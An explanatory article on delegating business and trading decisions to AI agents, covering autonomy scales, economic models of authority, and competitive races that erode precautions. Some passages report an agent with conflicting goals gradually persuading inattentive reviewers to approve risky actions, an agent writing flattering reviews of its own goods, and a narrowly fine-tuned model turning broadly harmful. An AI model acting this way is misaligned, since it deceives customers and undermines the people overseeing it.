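# Delegating corporate strategy and trading decisions to AI systems

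## What delegating a business decision to AI means

Delegating a business decision to AI means giving an AI system the authority to make it, rather than asking it for advice. Companies have let computer programs carry out trades for decades, and airlines, hotels and online shops let software set many of their prices. A newer development is the AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or sending emails, to pursue a goal someone has given it. Most current agents run on a language model, an AI system trained on text that can reason, write and use tools. This lets them make choices that older trading and pricing programs could not, such as which supplier to use or which product to drop.

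Three questions about delegating trading and strategy decisions to AI can have different answers: whether firms have good reason to do it, how much they have already delegated, and how far they will go. Competition and short-term profit may push firms to delegate before anyone knows it is safe. A firm may profit from delegating while its customers or its whole market bear the losses, which economists call an external cost. A firm that would gain may still hold back because its directors could not defend the choice if it went wrong.

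### Execution, operations and strategy

Execution means carrying out a choice that someone has already made. A fund that has decided to sell 200,000 shares, for example, can sell them all at once, which pushes the price down, or in small pieces through the day, which gives the price time to fall. Operations covers the recurring choices that keep a business going, such as what price to charge today and how much stock to reorder. Strategy covers the choices that determine what kind of business it is, such as which markets to enter, which companies to buy and whom to hire to run them.

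Management scholars make a similar distinction. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) repeats an analogy from the strategy literature in which strategy is designing and building a car, the business model is the car, and tactics are how one drives it. Ryanair chose low fares, a single class and secondary airports. Its baggage fees and constantly changing fares are tactics, which make sense only given that choice. On this account, a price change is a tactic and so belongs with operations.

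The three kinds of decision differ in how quickly people can tell whether a choice was good. A trading program can compare the price it got with the market price within minutes, and it has thousands of similar orders to learn from. A retailer that enters a new country takes years to learn whether it chose well, and it has only one case to judge from, during which much else changes. An AI system's good record in executing trades is therefore weak evidence that it would make good strategic decisions.

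Operational decisions can also add up to a strategic one. If software cuts a shop's prices by 2% a month for two years, they end up about 38% lower, and the shop has become a discounter although nobody chose that. Bohnsack and de Wet expect AI agents to move from tactics to running the business model, while owners set goals and constraints. Their argument is conceptual and rests on one start-up and an imagined future Ryanair.

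### Who decides in a company and in a trading firm

In a typical large company, the shareholders elect a board of directors and vote on a few major matters. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and keeps the largest decisions, such as a big acquisition, for itself. The chief executive runs the business and delegates authority to managers, usually with limits. For example, a manager might be free to change prices by up to 10% but need approval for larger changes. Economists call the party that delegates at each level the principal and the party it delegates to the agent. The agent's aims or information may differ from the principal's.

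In a trading firm, the portfolio manager decides what to hold and how much, and the trader turns that decision into orders. The risk officer sets limits on position sizes and losses, and can demand that the portfolio manager cut a position. Firms keep the risk officer separate from the portfolio manager because a person whose pay depends on this year's profit is a poor judge of how much risk the firm should take.

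An AI system can take over part of any of these jobs, and it matters which one. Software that slices up orders does some of the trader's work, while software that chooses the positions does the portfolio manager's. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jonathan Hall, then leaving the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation" but pointed out that delegation and the misalignment it brings are old problems.

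### A scale of delegation

Suppose an online shop buys a kettle for £28 and sells it for £40. Cutting the price by 10%, to £36, reduces the profit on each kettle from £12 to £8, so the shop must sell 50% more kettles to earn the same total profit. To decide whether to make the cut, the shop has to forecast how customers and rivals will react. It can involve AI in that decision in five ways.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the manager does |
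|---|---|---|
| AI informs | Reports that a rival has dropped to £35 and that the shop's own sales are falling | Thinks of the price cut, weighs it and enters the new price |
| AI recommends | Proposes £36 and forecasts that sales will rise by 60% | Accepts, alters or ignores the advice, and enters any new price |
| AI acts after human approval | Prepares the change to £36 in the shop's system | Clicks to approve or reject; without a click nothing happens |
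| AI acts within limits | Changes the price to £36 at once, because the shop allows moves of up to 15% | Sets the limits beforehand, and hears of the case only if the AI wants a bigger cut |
| AI acts with broad autonomy | Cuts the price as part of a plan of its own to raise the year's profit, and orders stock and advertising to match | Reads the results afterwards, if at all |

In the first two arrangements, the AI only advises. Under human approval, the AI carries out the action, but the manager still has the right to decide. Delegation in the strict sense begins when the AI acts within limits, because it can then change a price before anyone has looked at the change. Under broad autonomy, the AI has wider scope as well as less supervision, so the price cut becomes part of a larger plan that nobody approved.

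Such scales predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the user's role. The user can be an operator, who directs every action; a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work; a consultant, who gives preferences while the agent leads; an approver, who signs off on consequential steps; or an observer, who watches.

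*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), borrows the five roles from Feng and colleagues but defines the last, the observer, more loosely. Its observer sets boundaries in advance and monitors what happens inside them, while the observer in Feng and colleagues has an activity log and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. A firm that describes its staff as observers could therefore mean that its AI acts within limits or that it has broad autonomy.

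Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They take a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model and tools, changing only the user's role. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each action, while a simple program that does sums all day unsupervised has a lot. A better model therefore does not by itself move a firm to a higher level. Someone has to decide to give the AI more autonomy, and can do so for one decision at a time. The kettle shop might let an agent reorder stock unsupervised but still require a person to approve every price.

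The "user" in this framework can be another AI system, so a company could have one agent propose a decision and a second agent approve it. No human would have approved the decision, even though the arrangement would look like supervision on an organisation chart.

### How an AI agent gets a goal, tools and a budget

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden describes three stages in the development of AI. Around 2020, generative AI produced content on request. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason through a request. Agents now carry out a series of actions on their own.

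To set up an AI agent, a developer gives a language model a written goal, a set of tools and access to the accounts it will need. A tool is a function the model can call, for example, to look up last week's sales, change a price, send an email or pay an invoice. The model reads the goal and the current situation, then writes a request to use one tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This cycle repeats until the agent judges the task complete, the budget runs out or somebody stops it. The budget may limit the agent's spending, its computing use, or both.

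Swan AI, the start-up that Bohnsack and de Wet describe, sells an agent of this kind to other businesses. The client supplies a profile of the customers it wants, the campaign's aims and some basic message templates. The agent then compiles a list of prospects, writes to them, follows up, adjusts its approach to the replies and books a meeting. A human salesperson takes over once the meeting is booked.

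Agents can also work for longer between human checks. Mills cites measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The figure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A firm would want a far higher success rate from a system that pays its suppliers. But a 12-hour task contains many small decisions, and the person who checks the result sees few of them.

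The hardest part of delegating a business decision to AI is getting the goal right. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a primer for economists, use an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves out almost everything a shopkeeper would want to know, such as whether the agent may stake the whole sum on one product or write flattering reviews of its own goods. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract. Contracts between people don't cover every case either, but people fill many of the gaps from shared norms. Nobody can be sure how an AI agent will fill them, because training leaves the model's actual goals opaque even to its developer.

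Firms can respond by limiting what the agent can do. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the invoicing-software company Basware argues that instructions are no control at all and that an agent's real limits are its permissions. An invoice agent may need to read a supplier's record, but the finance system should stop it from changing the bank details there. The executive has a commercial interest in this argument, but the technical point is sound, because a payment system that blocks transfers above £5,000 will block them whatever the model writes. Permissions work well for limiting amounts and access but badly for controlling conduct, since no setting in a shop's software can reliably tell an honest product description from a misleading one.

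### Formal and actual authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while actual authority is control over how it turns out. Different parties can come to hold the two without any formal transfer.

A company that wants to buy a competitor might have an AI system screen 400 candidates and give the chief executive three, each with a two-page summary. The chief executive picks one and the board approves it. The board still holds the right to decide, and on the scale above the AI has only recommended. But no person has considered the other 397 companies, and what the directors know about the three comes from the system that chose them. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (2026), a review of 62 works on strategy, information systems and governance, similarly describes how algorithms that filter options and rank priorities can strongly shape decisions that managers still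 formally make.

Approval can also become a formality when reviewers have too many decisions to check. The Basware executive in TechRadar describes a reviewer who has a few hundred recommendations to clear by lunchtime, with no explanation of any of them, and ends up just clicking through. Mills likewise warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. Feng and colleagues add that an agent whose objective conflicts with the user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also think an agent that can earn money once a person has pressed "approve" carries much the same risk as one that earns money alone.

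All of this rests on reasoning and professional experience rather than measurements, which would be awkward to make. A manager who approves 99 proposals in 100 may have stopped reading them or may have a very good agent, and the approval rate doesn't show which. To find out, a firm would have to slip some bad proposals into the queue and count how many the manager approves.

It is not obvious that a person should always make the final decision. Hadfield and Koh report a model by the economist Zhong of a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. Those with a higher ratio of the first probability to the second should come later in the chain. For example, a manager who catches 30% of errors and spoils 2% of sound decisions would have a ratio of 15. An AI system that catches 60% and spoils 3% would have a ratio of 20, so it should go last. The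 model covers only choices between two options with a known right answer, so it fits checking an invoice far better than deciding whether to enter a new market. Regulators have also begun to doubt that a person can always make the final decision. Breeden said in the June speech that relying on a person for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

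### Altman's AI chief executive

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a company in which formal and actual authority would be separate at the top. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, November 2025), he said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggested that AI might run parts of the company, such as the finance department. Altman answered that AI should eventually run the whole company, and that it was only a few years from running most of a significant division. When Cowen objected that the public side of the job is becoming more important, Altman proposed to keep that side himself while the AI made the decisions.

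Two management scholars, Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra, call this a Mechanical Turk in reverse, after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. They object in *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, published in The Business Times, that a language model can only imitate the empathy and ethical judgment people expect of a leader. Their objection concerns whether an AI would lead well, not whether a board would appoint one. They also note that two firms, NetDragon Websoft and Dictador, have already given a bot the title of chief executive. They suspect these were publicity stunts, in which case the bots would hold the title without making the decisions.

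Altman's remark is a sign that people who run large companies take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that an AI could do the job or that other firms would want one. Altman sells AI, and presented the idea as a thought experiment to identify the obstacles. In the same conversation, Altman said OpenAI was still "very far" from having agents handle its own staff's routine messages and documents, probably because it had not tried. A year later, 2% of the 105 British financial firms that completed a full survey for the Bank of England and the FCA reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500.

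## When a single firm gains by delegating

A firm gains by delegating a decision to AI if the gain in accuracy, plus the savings in wages and time, exceeds the expected loss it bears from rare failures. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. This condition does not account for rivals, although a firm may also delegate because doing so changes how they behave.

### The delegation condition

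In symbols, the firm delegates if

N × v × (a − h) + S > p × min(L, E)

Here N is the number of decisions a year, and v is the value of each correct one. The AI gets a share a of the decisions right, and people get a share h. S is the yearly saving in wages and delay. p is the yearly chance that the AI causes a disaster that people would have avoided, and L is the cost of that disaster. E is the firm's equity, the value that would be left for its shareholders after it paid its debts. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but not their other wealth. The firm therefore counts only the smaller of L and E.

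A hypothetical firm makes 1,000 decisions a year, each worth $10,000 if correct. People are correct 70% of the time and the AI 76%, so the AI makes 60 more correct decisions a year, worth $600,000. Using the AI also saves $200,000, but it adds a 1% chance each year of a $100 million loss.

| Expected result per year | Firm that would bear the whole loss | Firm with $40 million of equity |
|---|---|---|
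| Gain in accuracy and savings | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected loss to the firm | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Net result for the firm | −$200,000 | +$400,000 |
| Expected loss to others | $0 | $600,000 |
| Net result for everyone | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |

The firm that would bear the whole loss declines, while the firm with $40 million of equity delegates, even though the AI is the same in both. If the disaster happens, lenders, customers or bystanders bear the other $60 million as an external cost. In this example, any firm with less than $80 million of equity would delegate, so the incentive to risk a failure is strongest for the firms least able to pay for it.

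Some of those who stand to lose can protect themselves. If all the remaining loss fell on a bank that understood the risk, the bank would charge about $600,000 a year more in interest. The firm's gain of $400,000 would become a loss of $200,000, so it would keep its human decision-makers. Others still bear the cost when the bank doesn't know what the firm has delegated, or when the victims never dealt with the firm. Legal liability alone does not make the firm bear the full cost, because a court can award $100 million against a firm that has only $40 million.

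The gain from delegating is also much easier to measure than the yearly chance of disaster. A firm would notice sixty extra good decisions in a thousand within a year, provided it learns quickly which decisions were right. The firm that bears the whole loss should delegate if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5% and decline if it is 1%. But the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 95% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher, so a firm that had gone ten years without one would still have little evidence about which risk it faced. A manager who expects to leave within two years has even less reason to estimate that risk.

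### The AI alone or a person using it

A firm can also let people decide with the AI's advice. Suppose that people who see the advice are right 79% of the time. The firm then gains $900,000 a year over unaided people, which is more than the $800,000 from delegating, even before counting the risk of disaster. If people use the advice badly and are right only 75% of the time, the firm gains $500,000, and delegating looks better.

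How well people use advice therefore matters as much as how good the AI is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models one common mistake, correlation neglect. If an analyst and an AI system have both read the same annual report, the AI's agreement is weak evidence that the analyst is right, and an analyst who treats it as fresh evidence becomes too confident. In the model, a person who weighed the advice correctly would do better than the AI alone, however good the AI became, because they would still have some information of their own to add. But if the person double-counts shared information, the firm does better without them once the AI is capable enough. This happens as soon as the AI is more accurate than the person if the two know mostly the same things, but the AI has to be clearly better if their knowledge overlaps less.

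Experiments support the idea that people use advice badly, though for a different reason. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Giving people AI assistance brought almost no benefit. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction.

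Suppose the AI in the invented firm is confident about 600 of the 1,000 decisions and gets 90% of those right, but only 55% of the other 400. Its overall accuracy is still 76%. If people make the 400 harder decisions and get 65% right, the firm ends up with 800 good decisions instead of 760. It saves less in wages than it would under full delegation, but the 40 extra good decisions are worth $400,000 a year, twice the total saving from full delegation.

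This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Moehring told Krass, a writer for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that the research concerned classification algorithms, which sort cases into categories, and not generative AI. A firm can check a classifier's numerical scores against thousands of past cases, but it has no comparable record for a language model that recommends an acquisition.

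### Authority and human effort

Economists' standard model of authority inside a firm comes from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 article *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects without knowing at first which is which. The best project for the boss is different from the best one for the subordinate, and some projects are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. A boss who has learned nothing will therefore accept the proposal of a subordinate who has done the research, as long as it beats doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole call the subordinate's actual control over the decision real authority, as opposed to the formal authority that the boss still has.

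The result depends on the assumptions that learning about the projects takes effort and that the boss and the subordinate want somewhat different things. A boss who often overrules the subordinate gets projects closer to what the boss wants, but gives the subordinate less reason to do the research. An AI system does not need this kind of motivation, but it can acquire real authority the same way a subordinate does.

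*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to this model. The AI has a fixed probability of learning the value of every project, which takes no effort, and if it does, it picks the one the firm likes best. The firm first decides whether the AI or the employee will have the final say, and the employee then decides how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks the final say can still recommend a project, and the other follows that recommendation if it has learned nothing itself.

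In an invented example, the best project is worth 100 to the firm and the employee's favourite is worth 80. The employee values the firm's best project half as much as their own favourite, and without an AI would identify the projects 80% of the time. If the AI succeeds with probability E and each extra bit of effort is steadily harder for the employee, the employee's success rate is 0.8 × (1 − E/2) when the employee decides and 0.8 × (1 − E) when the AI decides.

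| AI's success rate | Employee's success rate if the employee decides | Firm's payoff | Employee's success rate if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 64 | – | – |
| 30% | 68% | 64 | 56% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 71 | 32% | 70 |
| 90% | 44% | 86 | 8% | 91 |

The employee works less as the AI improves, and less still when the AI has the final say, because the research is then more likely to be wasted. Putting a weak AI in charge leaves the firm worse off than having no AI. At a 60% success rate, the AI is worth having, but the employee should decide. At 90%, the firm should let the AI decide, even though the employee then makes almost no effort. In this example, the employee's favourite option gives the firm 80% of the best payoff. In the model, letting the AI decide is always best once its success rate reaches that share.

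Athey and colleagues also show that a firm may not want the best AI available. If employees' effort depends strongly on the AI's reliability, a firm might choose a less reliable AI so that they keep paying attention. It might even choose one biased towards projects the employees dislike, so that they work harder to find an alternative before the AI's proposal is adopted by default. A firm that buys a general-purpose language model has little control over these properties, but it can get a similar effect by withholding the AI's recommendation until the employee has reached a view.

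Some evidence supports the effect on effort. Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident. Maryland Smith Research (2026) describes work by Manmohan Aseri, who finds that AI can demotivate top performers in competitive workplaces because it erodes their advantage over colleagues. This separate reason for working less could reduce effort even where people keep the final say.

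The most important assumption for delegation is that an AI chooses what the firm wants when it knows the answer and stays silent when it doesn't. Current AI does save effort, since running a model usually costs far less than a manager's time, but it doesn't reliably meet either condition. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which training a language model on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws also changed its behaviour in an unrelated one, and it suggested that a user with marriage troubles hire an assassin. Language models also often answer when they don't know the answer.

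The model includes disastrous projects, but nobody ever chooses one, so the right-hand side of the delegation condition is zero. A firm can therefore use the model to work out how delegation affects its staff's effort, but not whether the gain is worth the risk of a rare failure.

### Who should decide last

When a firm uses both a person and an AI, under Zhong's rule whichever has the higher ratio of errors corrected to new errors introduced goes last. In *Optimal Integration* (Management Science, 2025), Zhong adds that the last decision-maker's main job is to avoid adding errors, so they need not be the one who removes the most. People placed late in the chain should therefore work harder than those placed early, and concentrate on not spoiling sound decisions.

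In the earlier example, the manager catches 30% of errors and spoils 2% of sound decisions, while the AI catches 60% and spoils 3%. If 30% of proposals start out wrong, 11.3% are wrong at the end when the AI goes last, and 11.6% when the manager does. The order makes little difference, but using the AI alone would leave 14.1% wrong. If the AI spoils 5% of sound decisions instead of 3%, fewer decisions end up wrong when the manager goes last, though the difference is still less than half a percentage point.

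Zhong concludes that generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to belong last in the decision sequence, though it may hallucinate, producing something plausible but false. The rule assumes that the firm knows how often each party corrects bad decisions and spoils good ones. With current AI, a firm can measure both rates for checking invoices, but not for choosing markets or acquisitions.

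Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. An AI with the better ratio could still make a single mistake that costs $100 million. When some errors cost far more than others, a firm might sensibly let a person make the final call on the largest decisions, even if that person gets more of the small ones wrong.

### How much formal authority an AI needs

Athey and colleagues consider one decision at a time, while *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) looks at an AI that has to coordinate several. Gans uses the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". Three managers each make a decision, and the firm earns more if each decision is right in itself and if they all fit together. A retailer's store format, for example, has to suit the places where it opens stores. The strategist studies one decision and then either imposes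 an answer or announces a recommendation that the manager is free to ignore.

Giving an AI formal authority to decide makes a difference only when the manager would have ignored its advice. Gans gives the example of a manufacturer that must organise its supply chain and decide whether to enter a new market. For the supply chain, the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%, and the manager follows the AI's advice in 85% of cases. Formal authority therefore changes only the other 15% of cases and raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. For market entry, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, but the manager follows the advice only 40% of the time, so formal authority raises accuracy by 6 points. These figures exclude the benefit of coordinating decisions, which Gans counts separately and which also depends on how often managers disagree.

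The better the AI's analysis is, the less formal authority it needs. Formal authority also adds little when data are very scarce, because the AI has little to contribute. It is most valuable in between, when the AI has become useful but people don't yet trust it. Gans suggests production technology as an example, and would give the AI formal control over such choices under human oversight. Where data are plentiful, he would leave formal control with people, for accountability, and have the AI advise them.

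This argument depends on people agreeing with the AI more often when it has more data behind it. Gans assumes they do, but the fact-checking experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since people there gave too little weight even to a useful AI. If supply-chain managers discount the AI as much as the fact-checkers did, it would need formal authority in the area where Gans expects it not to need it.

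Gans calls his AI a "caricature" and the paper a thought experiment. His AI is strong on data and weak on judgment and persuasion. Current language models fit this description poorly, because they can argue fluently for entering a market with or without good evidence. Managers might therefore agree with the AI most readily on the decisions where it is least reliable.

Gans argues that a firm has no reason to transfer formal authority to an AI when its managers already accept nearly all of the AI's advice. If so, counting formal transfers would understate how much AI decides.

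### A chief executive with a private adviser

An AI with no formal authority can still change how a company runs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) study a chief executive who can consult an AI without telling the board. The chief executive finds a possible deal and then learns whether they can assess it. If they can't, they can ask the board, which gives good advice. But asking reveals that the chief executive needed help, and an independent board may dismiss them for it.

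The owners want a board that is tough enough to replace a weak chief executive but friendly enough for that person to ask for help. Let w be the chief executive's bonus if the deal succeeds, B the personal value of keeping the job, π the chance that the board is tough enough to dismiss someone who asks for help, b the chance that the board's advice works and k the chance that the AI's does. A chief executive who needs help will go to the board only if

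b × w + (1 − π) × B ≥ k × w + B

The left-hand side is the chief executive's payoff from asking the board, which brings better advice but also a risk of dismissal. The right-hand side is the payoff from asking the AI and keeping the job. Rearranging gives π ≤ (b − k) × w / B. As the AI improves, the right-hand side of this rearranged inequality shrinks, and the owners have to choose a friendlier board to keep the chief executive consulting the board.

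With the values that Ferreira and Li use in their charts, the board's advice works 60% of the time. Without AI, the owners choose a board with a 50% chance of dismissing a chief executive who asks for help. When an AI that works 20% of the time becomes available, that chance falls to about 28%, and the bonus falls by a sixth. The company keeps weak chief executives for longer and loses value. The chief executive is no better off, because lower pay cancels out the greater job security.

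In this model, the chief executive still goes to the board, and the AI does harm just by being available, even if no one uses it. A company could therefore find no sign of AI in its chief executive's decisions and still have a weaker board because of it. Ferreira and Li also consider an AI that makes the chief executive better at personally assessing deals. This raises the company's value, but it too leads to a friendlier board. Giving directors their own AI helps only partly, unless it improves their advice much more than it improves the chief executive's alternative to that advice.

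The result depends on three assumptions: the board gives better advice than the AI, nobody can tell beforehand whether an AI's answer is right, and the chief executive can use AI in secret. The last clearly holds today, since anyone with a phone can consult a language model privately. It is also hard to verify an answer to a strategic question before acting on it. Whether directors still give better advice than the best AI models is less certain, and probably varies between boards. If they don't, the chief executive in the theoretical model stops asking them for advice, and the board can no longer tell from requests for help who is struggling.

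In Ferreira and Li's model, chief executives want to keep their jobs but do not deliberately choose the wrong deal. *When Corporate AI Adoption Backfires* (Chen and Han, 2026) allows for chief executives who do. As Ferreira and Li summarise the paper, AI gives a biased chief executive more detailed and precise information, which leaves more scope for biased decisions. For example, a chief executive who wants to run a bigger company may have ten possible acquisitions that look alike on a rough analysis. A finer analysis could identify the one that adds most to the company's size while still looking acceptable to shareholders. Shareholders can rewrite the chief executive's contract to limit the damage, but this is costly, and AI can end up reducing profits.

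The main assumption here is that the executive has aims that differ from the shareholders' and controls how the company uses the information. The AI only has to supply finer information, which current systems can do wherever a company has detailed records. In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI serves the owners and limits the harm a self-interested employee can do. In Chen and Han's model, the self-interested executive uses the AI, so a more accurate AI can make the owners worse off even if it does exactly what the executive asks.

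## How competition pushes firms to delegate

In a market with few sellers, a firm that delegates changes what its rivals find profitable, and their response can increase or eliminate its gain. Several economists and AI researchers argue that competition can lead every firm to delegate even though all of them would be better off if none did. Economic models show that this can happen, but that it depends heavily on what rivals can see, who bears the losses and what customers will pay for.

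### Delegating to change how rivals behave

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone with a different objective in order to change how rivals behave. The economist John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985, using the example of a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. The newcomer profits from entering only if the monopolist doesn't start a price war. Once the newcomer has arrived, a monopolist who cares only about profit would rather share the market, so the newcomer enters. But if the monopolist's owner has already put a manager in charge who would start a price war regardless, the newcomer stays away, and the owner earns more than by deciding in person.

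Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study two firms that are already in the market. Each owner wants only profit, but can pay a manager partly for sales revenue. The manager then maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue

where α is the weight on profit. Revenue takes no account of costs, so a manager with an α of 0.75 acts as if each unit cost 75% of its true cost, and produces more. The managers know each other's contracts when they decide how much to make. An AI agent with the same instruction could take the manager's place.

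Suppose each unit costs 30 to make and the price is 60 minus the two firms' total output. If neither owner delegates, each firm makes 10 units at a margin of 10 per unit and earns 100. If one owner appoints an agent with an α of 0.75, the rival expects this agent to expand and cuts its own output, because making as much as before would push the price down too far. If both owners appoint agents, the best α for each is 0.8.

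| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 10 and 10 | 40 | 100 and 100 | 200 |
| One delegates | 15 and 7.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 | 253 |
| Both delegate | 12 and 12 | 36 | 72 and 72 | 288 |

Delegating raises an owner's earnings from 100 to 112.5 if the rival does not delegate, and from 56.25 to 72 if the rival does. Both owners therefore delegate, and each earns 72 instead of the 100 they would have earned if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

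Customers benefit from this race. The difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay rises by 88, while the firms together lose 56, so the race can benefit society even though it hurts every firm in it.

The commitment works only if rivals can see it. If the first owner appoints the aggressive agent in secret, the rival keeps making 10 units, and the owner's profit falls to about 86. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn each other's contracts over time, because firms seldom change them. An AI agent's instructions are a weaker commitment because the owner can rewrite them in a minute, so a rival that cut its output in response might no longer face an aggressive agent a week later.

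Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might be able to read each other's code, which would make their commitments visible. This could also help firms avoid the dilemma. In theory, two such agents can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each can cooperate on condition that the other's program does too.

Hadfield and Koh add that an owner could choose an AI's aims much more freely than a manager's, and they warn of a possible "race to the bottom" in bargaining. If a buyer and a seller each instruct an agent to reject any deal that gives its owner less than 60% of the gains, the agents can never agree, and both owners miss out on the gains.

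The result reverses when firms compete by setting prices for products that differ somewhat. Each owner then wants an agent who cares less about sales and keeps the price high, because this encourages the rival to raise its price too. Sklivas (1987), in the RAND Journal of Economics, also finds that delegation brings firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition and firms that compete on price closer to collusion. Online shops set prices and can change them daily, so they probably fit the price competition case better. Strategic delegation would then benefit the shops at their customers' expense.

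There is little evidence that owners choose managers' incentives in this way. Chopin's *Executive compensation in oligopolies* estimated how executives' pay varied with profits and sales, and the results did not confirm the theory. Most firms rewarded managers for higher profits. Owners have had decades to use strategic delegation with human managers, so it seems unlikely to be their main reason for delegating to AI.

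### When a rival has lower costs

Lower costs are a more ordinary pressure to delegate. Suppose that, in the same market, delegating to AI cuts a firm's unit cost from 30 to 27 but adds an expected loss of 30 a year from rare failures. Suppose also that the firm has enough equity to bear this loss in full.

| | Profit if the rival holds back | Profit if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 100 | 81 |
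| Firm delegates | 114 | 91 |

Each firm earns more by delegating, whatever the other does, but when both delegate, each earns 91 instead of the 100 it would earn if neither did. Competition forces the firms to pass much of the cost saving on to customers, while each firm still bears its own risk of failure. In this example, both firms delegate and end up worse off at any expected loss between 21 and 40. Below 21, both gain from delegating, and above 44, neither delegates.

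Customers gain 42 when the price falls from 40 to 38, while the firms together lose 18. Society therefore loses only if the failures also cost outsiders more than 24 a year. The numbers are invented, but they show that firms can delegate against their common interest even when they pay for their own failures. They also show that the case for public concern depends mostly on the harm to outsiders.

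### Racing by cutting precautions

Firms can also compete by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

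A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the two are equal:

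s = μ / (n × e)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and three others.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
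| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this table, disaster is more likely when there are more rivals, and less likely when there is less enmity between them or capability matters more. Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because teams can tell when cutting precautions would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity, so a leader with a narrow lead takes almost no precautions.

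The model fits ordinary companies only loosely. In the model, the winner takes everything and a disaster ruins every team. But the second-best retailer in a town still makes sales, and a company usually benefits when a competitor fails. A cautious firm can let its rivals go first, learn from their mistakes and pick up their customers. The race for speed among trading firms fits the model better, because the fastest trader can take most of the profit from an opportunity, and a crash can hit everyone in the market.

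### The argument from AI risk

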